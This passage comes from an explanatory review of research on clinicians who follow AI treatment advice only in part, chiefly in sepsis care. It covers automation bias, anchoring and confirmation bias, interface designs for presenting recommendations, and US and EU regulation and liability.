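Adjacent plans become slightly less common with good advice and much more common with poor advice, even though every physician who changed plans followed the same rule of moving one step toward the advice, regardless of its quality. This happens because physicians tend to start closer to good advice, so one step often takes them to the recommended plan. The rule doesn't reproduce the full drop from 48.7% to 21.3% that the researchers found with good advice, so some physicians may also have distinguished good advice from poor.

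Six patients are also very few for a test of discernment. Each recommendation is either optimal for a patient or not, so a success rate of 31.8% implies that the AI recommended an optimal plan for about two of them. Comparing good with poor advice therefore means comparing roughly two patients with four others, and the two groups differed in much more than the advice.

The panel rated the plans before the experiment began, so a plan's rating does not depend on how a physician arrived at it. The odds ratio of 48 therefore means that when the AI's plan was poor, the best plans were usually one step away from it. For these patients, moving part of the way towards the AI's plan improved decisions. If the best plans had been on the far side of the grid, the same movement would have made decisions worse.

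Some of the gain may also come from physicians simply adopting the recommendation. Adoption rose by about 19 percentage points, and the rise did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. A 19-point rise for the two patients with good advice would by itself add about six points to the overall rate of optimal choices, provided no physician gave up another optimal plan. Adoption for the other four patients would have offset part of that gain, because some physicians would have given up optimal plans for worse ones.

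Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a single discordant recommendation made physicians reconsider the patient. Seven of the 158 physicians who left comments said something similar, and five of the seven had seen the single recommendation. Physicians shown the single recommendation were more likely to report second-guessing their plan, but they did not report reassessing the patient significantly more often (p = 0.16). The researchers added the analysis of adjacent plans after collecting the data, to explain the main result, so a new experiment would need to test its findings.

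Outside sepsis, physicians have made better management decisions with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians who used GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than those who didn't, though they took longer and did not necessarily outperform GPT-4 alone. The trial supports the idea that AI advice can improve a plan with many parts, but it doesn't show that the improvement came from following only some of the advice.

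### Automation bias: adopting advice that is wrong

Adoption rose equally for good and poor recommendations, which may be a sign of automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It says the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

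A randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026 tested directly for automation bias. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports that 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the physicians received recommendations without errors, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

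Physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the error-free group. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The advice contained errors in only three of their six cases. If their scores on the other three were unaffected, they lost about 28 points on average in the cases where the AI was wrong. This happened even though consulting the AI was optional and the physicians had been trained to question its advice.

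The trial had no group without AI, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from bad advice with the lost benefit of good advice. If similar physicians would have scored 79% on their own, the flawed advice would have lowered their score by only about six points. Sivaraman and colleagues compared advice with no advice, which is one reason their results look more favourable. Their participants were also specialists working in their own field, and they saw a short recommendation without an argument for it. A language model can produce fluent arguments for a wrong diagnosis, which clinicians may find harder to resist than a short recommendation.

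The scoring covered possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them and the next steps, so physicians could have accepted the AI's advice on some of these parts and rejected it on others. The published scores are totals, so readers can't tell whether they did. An error in one part may have caused errors in the rest, since a physician who accepts the wrong diagnosis will tend to choose tests that suit it.

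Radiologists have shown the same weakness with a simpler kind of advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw a suggested category, supposedly from an AI, before rating how suspicious each mammogram looked. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. This study, too, compared wrong advice with right advice.

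Experience reduced the harm but did not remove it. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found a similar tendency in studies that analysed correct and incorrect advice separately. Experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow incorrect advice. Participants generally agreed with incorrect advice less often than with correct advice, but still followed it often enough to lose accuracy.

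People sometimes follow recommendations they doubt. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small pilot study of mostly nurses, participants gave incorrect recommendations lower trust ratings than correct ones. They still accepted half of the incorrect recommendations and rejected about one in six of the correct ones.

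A low overall rate of harm can be misleading because it depends on how often the AI is wrong. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), wrong AI answers misled pathologists in 12 of 5,264 assessments, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 assessments, so it misled pathologists in 10% of those. The same susceptibility would cause far more harm with an AI as unreliable as the sepsis model was in complex cases.

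### Anchoring: moving towards a number because it is there

A clinician who moves part of the way towards an AI's recommendation may have learned something from it, or she may be anchoring, which means giving information too much influence because she saw it while deciding. The final decision can look the same in both cases, but only a clinician who had learned from the recommendation would have moved less towards a worse one.

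Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, looked for anchoring in 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later they repeated the task with estimates on the screen from a real AI, which was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. For half of the images in each round, a ten-second countdown put the experts under pressure.

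With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The researchers modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's first estimate, with a weight of 0.55, and the AI's, with a weight of 0.44. Time pressure raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48. The experts moved towards the AI's estimate whether or not doing so would improve their own.

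Giving the AI's estimate roughly half the weight is reasonable when it is about as accurate as the clinician's own, but not for images on which the AI was badly wrong.

The figure of 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence. An expert who ignored the AI but looked at the image more carefully the second time would tend to get closer to the truth, and so to any reasonably accurate AI estimate. As in the radiotherapy study, no group decided twice without AI, so the size of this effect is unknown.

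The same experts did less well when Rosbach and colleagues turned the estimates into a yes-or-no decision. One method of DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells in a sample, so the researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 67 of 560 assessments, the expert's revised estimate crossed the threshold to agree with the AI. These changes corrected 29 mistakes and created 38.

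Compromises can reduce the average error and still lead to worse decisions. Suppose a sample contains 26% tumour cells. A pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 10%, and she settles on 24%. Her error shrinks from 14 percentage points to two, but she wrongly concludes that the sample has too few tumour cells for the test. The same could happen with a sepsis patient if a small change in a measurement or dose determined whether a doctor started another treatment.

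Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 harmful switches by all 560 assessments and report an automation bias rate of 7%. As with the lung pathology trial, the rate would have been higher if they had divided only by the assessments in which the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong. Harmful switches were no more frequent under time pressure, but they were more serious, with an average error of 27.8 points instead of 19.4.

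### Confirmation bias: accepting the parts that agree

People can also be selective in the wrong way, by giving more weight to advice that matches what they already think. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, looked for this confirmation bias in the same experiment. They examined cases in which an expert's first estimate had been wrong and compared what happened when the AI's estimate was close to it with what happened when it was further away:

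| AI's estimate | Weight on the expert's first estimate | Weight on the AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Within 15 points, and wrong in the same direction | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| More than 15 points away | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The experts seemed to rely most on the AI when it made the same mistake they had, and they were more confident in those decisions. An expert who treats the AI's agreement as independent evidence will overestimate the strength of that evidence. This resembles the radiologists' double counting in the chest X-ray experiment.

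These weights are less certain than they look. The first row includes only cases in which the expert's final estimate was also wrong in the same direction. This excludes experts who saw a similar but mistaken AI estimate and then corrected themselves. It is also hard to determine statistically which of two estimates influenced the result when they are close. The finding that confidence rose with agreement depends less on separating the two weights.

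Confirmation bias is a particular danger when advice has several parts. Suppose a doctor already intends to give fluid, and an AI recommends fluid and a vasopressor. She accepts the fluid advice, dismisses the vasopressor and feels surer of her original plan. A record would show that she followed half of the recommendation, even though she dismissed the only part that could have improved her plan.

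Physicians in the sepsis experiment tended to accept the AI's plan for fluid and adjust its plan for vasopressors. Sivaraman and colleagues think this is because there is more equipoise about fluid, so physicians lose less by following the AI. Physicians may also have accepted the fluid advice more often because it was closer to what they would have done.

### The cost of refusing good advice

Using AI advice selectively improves decisions only if clinicians tend to reject the advice when it is wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, most of the advice that doctors rejected was correct. The doctors diagnosed ear diseases from images, saw an AI's diagnosis and then made a final diagnosis. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these and were right in 96% of them. They rejected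 it in the other 104 and were right in only 32%.

Professors of otology, the most senior doctors in the study, rejected the AI's answer more often than the trainees did, but even they were right in only 11 of their 26 rejections. The AI was accurate enough that most of the doctors would have done better to defer to it more. In the sepsis experiment, by contrast, always following the AI would have been much worse than ignoring it.

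Examiners looking for early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet changes, also lost accuracy by disregarding correct AI suggestions. According to *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, this led to a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Correct suggestions led examiners to fix a mistake in only about 8%.

Doctors sometimes change a diagnosis after seeing AI advice for reasons other than the advice. In the ear study, doctors corrected 384 of their first diagnoses after seeing the AI's answer and abandoned 46 correct ones. The AI had agreed with the doctor's original diagnosis in 33 of those 46 cases.

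## How should AI advice be presented if clinicians will follow it in part?

The evidence so far favours starting with one simple recommendation. Letting the clinician change each component separately also makes sense, although researchers have not tested that feature on its own. Lists of options have had mixed results with physicians. Support for more elaborate designs, such as discussing each point with the AI, comes mainly from experiments on lay participants.

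### One recommendation, six displays

In the opening example, the AI recommends starting fluid and a vasopressor immediately, while the doctor would rather give the fluid first. A developer could present this advice in at least six ways. The doses and risks below are invented.

| Design | What the screen might show | What it lets the doctor do |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recommendation | "Give 500 mL of fluid and start norepinephrine now" | Follow, change or ignore the plan, with no help in deciding which part to change |
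| Evidence for each component | Norepinephrine rather than dopamine: strong evidence. Starting it now rather than later: very weak evidence | Find the part of the plan with the least support |
| Order of treatment | "Both now" next to "Fluid now, norepinephrine in an hour if blood pressure is still low" | Agree to both treatments but postpone one |
| Ranked alternatives | Risk of death: both now 24%, fluid only 26%, norepinephrine only 29% | See what she might lose by departing from the first choice |
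| Detail on request | The simple recommendation, with everything else behind a button | Decide how much to read |
| Her own plan first | She enters her plan, and the screen then highlights the timing of norepinephrine | Concentrate on the point of disagreement |

A developer could combine several of these. For example, the doctor might enter her plan, see the one point where the AI's advice differs from it, and open the evidence on that point only if she wanted to.

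### Evidence for each component

Trial evidence is easy to divide between components, such as the drug and its timing, but a model's estimates are harder to divide. The AI Clinician estimates a value for each pair of fluid and vasopressor doses, so a separate score for the vasopressor would hide that its value depends on the fluid dose.

One solution is to recalculate the whole plan whenever the doctor changes part of it. An interface in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* worked roughly this way, letting physicians select a plan and see the patient's estimated risk under it. If the doctor in our example removed norepinephrine, the display could show the risk rising from 24% to 26%, and whether the model would now recommend more fluid. But if the estimates are based on only 100 similar patients, a difference of two percentage points means almost nothing, and the display should present the plans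 as tied.

The closest design tested on physicians comes from Everett and colleagues' diagnostic trial. A table listed each possible diagnosis, marked whether it came from the physician, the AI or both, and summarised the evidence for and against it. Physicians' scores rose after they used the system, but no group used it without this table, so we can't tell how much the table helped.

*CHORAL* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents discuss a patient's prognosis and clinicians can read the discussion, which gave them specific points to check and challenge. The study has the same limitation, however, because it compared complete systems that also differed in how they retrieved and presented information. One participant's account also suggests a risk that a visible discussion will reassure clinicians who haven't examined it in detail.

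### Both treatments now, or one after the other?

A model can offer the doctor's plan as an option only if it includes that plan and tracks treatment over periods shorter than four hours. The model in the 2026 sepsis experiment did not include the doctor's plan.

Adding if-then plans requires some care with the statistics. In a hypothetical example, doctors gave 100 past patients fluid first. Sixty responded, and six of them died. The other 40 did not respond and received norepinephrine, and 14 of them died. In total, 20% died, compared with 22% of similar patients who received both treatments at once.

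A doctor who decides to give fluid first and wait before starting norepinephrine doesn't yet know whether her patient will respond to fluid, so the display should show the death rate for all 100 patients treated this way, which was 20%. Comparing only those who went on to receive norepinephrine, of whom 35% died, with patients who received both treatments at once would make waiting look dangerous. Even a comparison that includes all 100 patients could mislead if doctors tended to start both treatments at once for sicker patients.

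The display should also show when to reassess the patient and what to look for. A reminder at that time would make clinicians less likely to forget a vasopressor they had postponed.

### Suggesting what to find out first

While a clinician waits, an AI can also help by suggesting what information to collect. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents SepsisLab, a system built for this purpose. It helps clinicians diagnose sepsis, a decision that comes before choosing between fluid and a vasopressor.

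SepsisLab predicts whether a patient will develop sepsis in the next four hours. When laboratory results are missing, it tries many plausible values for them and measures how much the predicted risk varies. It then ranks the missing tests by how much each is expected to reduce that uncertainty. Before ordering a test, the clinician can select it and see how the range of predictions would probably narrow.

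This was an efficient way to choose tests when tried on past records. The researchers measured accuracy by how often the model gave a higher risk to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. It did so 79% of the time without any laboratory results, 89% with the 9.6% of results that the system selected, and 90% with all of them.

The evidence from clinicians is much more limited. Six clinicians who had helped shape the prototype's design each tried it for about 30 minutes. All of them liked the test recommendations, and two said the system felt less like a competitor than a tool that gives a final answer would. The study doesn't show whether they made better decisions.

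This design suits partial reliance because a clinician can order a suggested test and still ignore the predicted risk. However, the test that most improves the model's prediction may not be the most useful one for the clinician. For example, a blood test might make the prediction more certain after she has already decided to treat the patient for sepsis. Raising the patient's legs might help her decide whether to give more fluid, but a model can recommend only the tests its developers included.

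### How many alternatives should physicians see?

Developers have reason to worry about offering too many options. In 1995, Redelmeier and Shafir asked physicians about a patient with hip pain whom they were about to refer to a surgeon. When the physicians could also try one drug, 47% chose to do so, but when they could choose between two drugs, only 28% chose to try either. The researchers suggested that the difficulty of choosing between the drugs led physicians to stay with the existing plan.

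In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) found the opposite. They randomly assigned 402 US primary care physicians to see either one alternative to a treatment plan or several. The advice did not come from an AI, but it resembled the alerts that hospital software already shows.

| Existing plan | Alternative | Chose an alternative when shown one | Chose an alternative when shown several |
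|---|---|---|---|
| Refer a patient with hip pain to a surgeon | Keep the referral and add an anti-inflammatory drug | 57.5% | 67.8% |
| Prescribe more opioids for back pain | Prescribe an anti-inflammatory drug instead | 30.5% | 56.4% |
| Both scenarios | | 44.0% | 62.1% |

The hip scenario is especially relevant here, because physicians could change one part of a plan while keeping the rest.

Random choice can't explain most of the result, although it might have produced some increase because a longer list contains more alternatives. A physician choosing at random would switch from the existing plan half of the time with one alternative, two-thirds of the time with two, and 80% of the time with four. But in the back pain scenario, the share choosing an alternative was 55.2% with two, 58.8% with three and 55.2% with four.

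The trial measured only whether physicians changed the plan, so it does not show that more options lead to better decisions. Altinger and colleagues deliberately made the existing plan and the alternatives all reasonable, and told physicians to assume there was no single right answer. Moving away from opioids may well be desirable in practice, but the trial did not test whether it is.

In the 2026 sepsis experiment, which did measure quality, physicians did no better when the AI gave them several options to consider than when they had no AI. One physician thought the extra detail could slow people down as they tried to work out why the AI had suggested it. Sivaraman and colleagues suspect that the lists of options drew effort away from thinking about the patient.

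The two results may be compatible. The alternatives in Altinger's trial were similar drugs, so a physician could decide to use an anti-inflammatory and then pick almost any of them. The sepsis options could conflict, leaving the physician to work out which was right. If so, a developer should list alternatives when they are variations on one component, such as two suitable vasopressors, and be more careful about listing conflicting strategies. Nobody has tested this rule directly, and the trials differed in their patients, physicians and measures of success.

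### Simple advice with detail on request

After their experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues proposed "progressive disclosure". The screen would first show the most direct advice, and the clinician could open further options. This design keeps the simplicity of the format that did best in the experiment, but Sivaraman and colleagues did not test the design itself.

Clinicians may not open details that are hidden behind a button. According to *AI Support Shifts Antibiotic Switching Decisions*, HealthManagement.org's summary of a study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, UK clinicians seldom used the available explanations when deciding whether to switch patients from intravenous to oral antibiotics. They still often disregarded incorrect recommendations, so opening an explanation isn't the only way to catch an error. Even so, developers shouldn't hide essential information. If the AI has no record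 of fluid that the patient received in the ambulance, the doctor needs to see that next to the recommended fluid dose.

Sivaraman and colleagues also suggest flagging complex cases, because their model was least reliable on them. A stronger version would withhold the recommendation in those cases. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) found that clinicians who were told an AI had abstained made fewer false positive errors about who needed treatment, but more false negative errors.

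An AI could also abstain on one component of a decision, for example by recommending a fluid dose but giving no advice about the vasopressor. This would reflect its uncertainty more accurately than a confident guess. But if clinicians took the missing advice as a reason not to give the drug, some patients who needed it might go without it. The display would have to make clear that the AI is giving no advice about the vasopressor, not advising clinicians to withhold it.

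### Recording a plan before seeing the advice

Asking people to decide first is one of several "cognitive forcing" techniques, which interrupt quick decisions so that people think more carefully. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos studied them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with lay participants that influenced the design of the 2026 sepsis study. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these techniques reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the advice and an explanation, but participants tended to dislike the designs that helped them most.

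The evidence from physicians is less encouraging. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered first did no better than those who saw the AI first. They took slightly longer per case (688 seconds compared with 631), though the difference was not statistically significant. Six of the 43 physicians assigned to answer first did not fully follow the instructions, and some of them gave the AI the case without their own answers. More clinicians might try to avoid this step on a busy ward.

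Physicians who answered first were also less likely to question the AI. A third of them wrote nothing to it beyond the required case and answers, compared with 11% of those who saw the AI first. The 14 answer-first physicians who wrote nothing more all still revised their answers after reading the AI's analysis.

Having clinicians record a plan before seeing the AI's advice helps measure the advice's influence and lets the display highlight disagreements, but these findings don't justify requiring it for every decision. If a hospital asks for a plan, the form must allow if-then plans. Otherwise the doctor in the opening example would have to enter "fluid, no vasopressor", and the screen would exaggerate her disagreement with the AI.

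### Discussing each point with an AI

*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) tested a more demanding design on 153 lay participants, who predicted whether a university would admit graduate applicants. One group decided alone. A second made a prediction, then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation. A third used sliders to show how much each attribute, such as an applicant's grades, should count for or against admission. They then saw the AI's judgment of each attribute and could argue with the AI through a chatbot.

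The AI could change its mind too. Its new opinion about an attribute was a weighted average of its old opinion and the person's:

New opinion = [(1 − U) × AI's opinion + S × person's opinion] / (1 − U + S)

U is the AI's uncertainty and S is the strength of the participant's argument, both from 0 to 1. Suppose the AI counts an applicant's grades as +13 percentage points towards admission, while the participant counts them as −5. If U is 0.4 and S is 0.6, the two opinions get equal weight and the AI's figure becomes +4. If S is only 0.2, the AI's figure becomes +8.5.

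A language model scored the arguments for qualities such as clarity, logic and evidence. A similar system in medicine might therefore yield to a doctor who argued well for a bad plan, and its agreement could make her more confident in the plan.

The researchers chose hard cases on which the AI was right only about half of the time. These were the main results:

| | Decided alone | Advice with explanation | Deliberation |
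|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per decision | 23 seconds | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |
| Average accuracy | Not significantly different from either AI group | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| Accepted the AI's answer when it was wrong | | 65% | 47% |
| Failed to use the AI's answer when it was right | | 29% | 32% |
| Median weight of advice | | 0.54 | 0.09 |

Deliberation led to better decisions than advice with an explanation, but not clearly better ones than having no AI. Participants who deliberated barely moved towards the AI's prediction. The AI was wrong half of the time, so their reluctance to follow it prevented many errors. The researchers acknowledge that the same reluctance could lead to worse decisions with a more accurate AI.

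It is also unclear whether the discussion itself caused the difference. The deliberation group had to state an opinion about every attribute before seeing the AI's, while the group that received an explanation gave only an overall prediction. Thinking through each attribute first may have been enough to make people keep their own view.

Separating the attributes helped some people find a specific fault. The AI rated applicants lower if they came from Asia and higher if they came from the US, and 15 of the 48 participants who deliberated noticed a bias. A doctor who can see each component might similarly spot one unacceptable part of an otherwise sensible plan.

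Using this design for sepsis faces two obstacles. The first is time. Physicians in the sepsis experiment typically spent less than two minutes on an entire decision, so discussion would suit a planned review better than a sudden fall in blood pressure. The second is that the attributes were reasons for a single yes-or-no answer, and the system added up their contributions. In sepsis, a doctor and an AI could agree on the fluid and the vasopressor separately and still arrive at a bad combination.

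### Narrowing the choices

An AI can show a set of options that probably contains the right answer, instead of recommending just one. Conformal prediction methods build such sets. The developer chooses a target rate for including the correct answer, such as 90%, and uses cases with known answers to decide how large the sets must be. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that the sets then contain the correct answer at that rate on average. The sets are larger when the model's prediction is less certain.

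*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which participants did difficult classification tasks with no help, with fixed-size sets of possible answers, or with conformal sets. Both kinds of set contained the right answer equally often. The conformal sets improved people's decisions. But the participants were not clinicians treating patients, and researchers still have no clear account of how best to use a set.

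A clinician could also misread a set that contains only one diagnosis. Suppose an AI's sets include the right diagnosis for 90 of 100 patients. Fifty patients have a set with a single diagnosis, which is right for 42 of them (84%). The other 50 have larger sets, which include the right diagnosis for 48 of them (96%). The AI meets a 90% target overall, but a clinician who expects a single diagnosis to be right 90% of the time will be too confident. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) warns about this problem. In practice, single-diagnosis sets are often more accurate than other predictions, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

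A more basic difficulty for sepsis treatment is that nobody has the correct answers needed to choose the size of the treatment set. A developer could use the treatments that past doctors chose, but this would guarantee only that the set usually includes what a doctor would have done, not that it includes the best treatment.

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, went further and prevented people from choosing anything outside the set. Their system scales the AI's scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then allows every action within a chosen distance of the best. (It also adds a small random boost to the other scores, which I leave out here.) If fluid and a vasopressor together scored 1, fluid alone 0.9 and a vasopressor alone 0.7, a distance of 0.2 would leave the doctor with the first two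 plans, while a distance of 0.05 would leave only the AI's recommendation.

The researchers tested this with 1,600 people playing a game about containing wildfires. Players with restricted choices did about 30% better than players on their own and slightly more than 2% better than the AI alone. Most of the gain over playing alone probably came from the AI, which was much better at the game than the players. The small gain over the AI shows that the players also contributed.

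That condition did not hold in the complex sepsis cases, where always following the AI would have been worse than ignoring it. A restricted list based on that model could easily have excluded the best plan. Finding the right distance would also be hard. Straitouri and colleagues found it by comparing scores across many games at different distances, but nobody could responsibly experiment this way on critically ill patients.

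### What the law requires of the display

In the United States, the way software presents its advice can affect whether the Food and Drug Administration regulates it as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that makes recommendations to clinicians, but only if they can review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images.

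In its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support, the FDA interpreted this exemption narrowly. Software that offered a list of treatment options could qualify, but software that gave a specific directive generally could not. Under the more flexible guidance of January 2026, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements against software that recommends a single option, if that option is the only clinically appropriate one and the software meets the other conditions.

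This change may do little for the sepsis example. Giving fluid first and giving both treatments at once are both defensible, so neither is the only appropriate option. The FDA also considers whether a clinician has time to review the basis for the advice, and a doctor treating unstable shock may not have that time. Developers can still sell software outside the exemption, but they have to meet the requirements for medical devices. They therefore have some reason to prefer lists, even though lists did not improve physicians' decisions in the sepsis experiment.

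Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act regulates the clinician's control over the output more directly. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing them can interpret the output, stay aware of automation bias and decide to "disregard, override or reverse" the output in any particular situation. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment before sale, as most software that informs treatment decisions does. The requirement was due to apply to such devices from August 2027, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect in July 2026, postponed it to 2 August 2028.

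Article 14 does not mention following part of a recommendation. A screen with one button to accept the whole plan and another to reject it might comply, as long as the doctor could then enter her own orders. Separate controls for the fluid and the vasopressor would make it easier to override only one. A system that blocked every option outside the AI's preferred set, like the one in the wildfire game, would be hard to reconcile with the article.

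### Who is liable for a partly followed plan?

The law on liability is largely unsettled when a clinician follows only part of an AI's advice. In the US and many other countries, malpractice liability generally depends on whether the clinician provided reasonable care and, if not, whether this harmed the patient. A clinician can therefore be liable even after following the AI's advice, and is not automatically negligent for departing from it.

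The doctor in the opening example could point out that giving fluid first is the guideline's default. Her case would be weaker if she had postponed the vasopressor and then not reassessed the patient. She could also be liable for a harmful combination even if the AI had proposed half of it, because she ordered the whole plan.

A developer might argue that its product recommended a different plan from the one that caused the harm. The patient might reply that the developer knew clinicians would change parts of the advice and should have warned them which combinations were dangerous. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes clear that software is a product, and it covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It has no specific rule for advice followed in part, so courts will have to decide how much the clinician's changes matter.

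A display that records each recommended component and the doctor's reason for changing it would help a court reconstruct the decision. The record could protect a doctor who had a good reason, such as an ultrasound result that the AI didn't have, but it could also count against one who repeatedly dismissed correct warnings. Clinicians who fear this may follow advice they doubt or enter a standard excuse, so a hospital should decide who can see these records before it asks for them.
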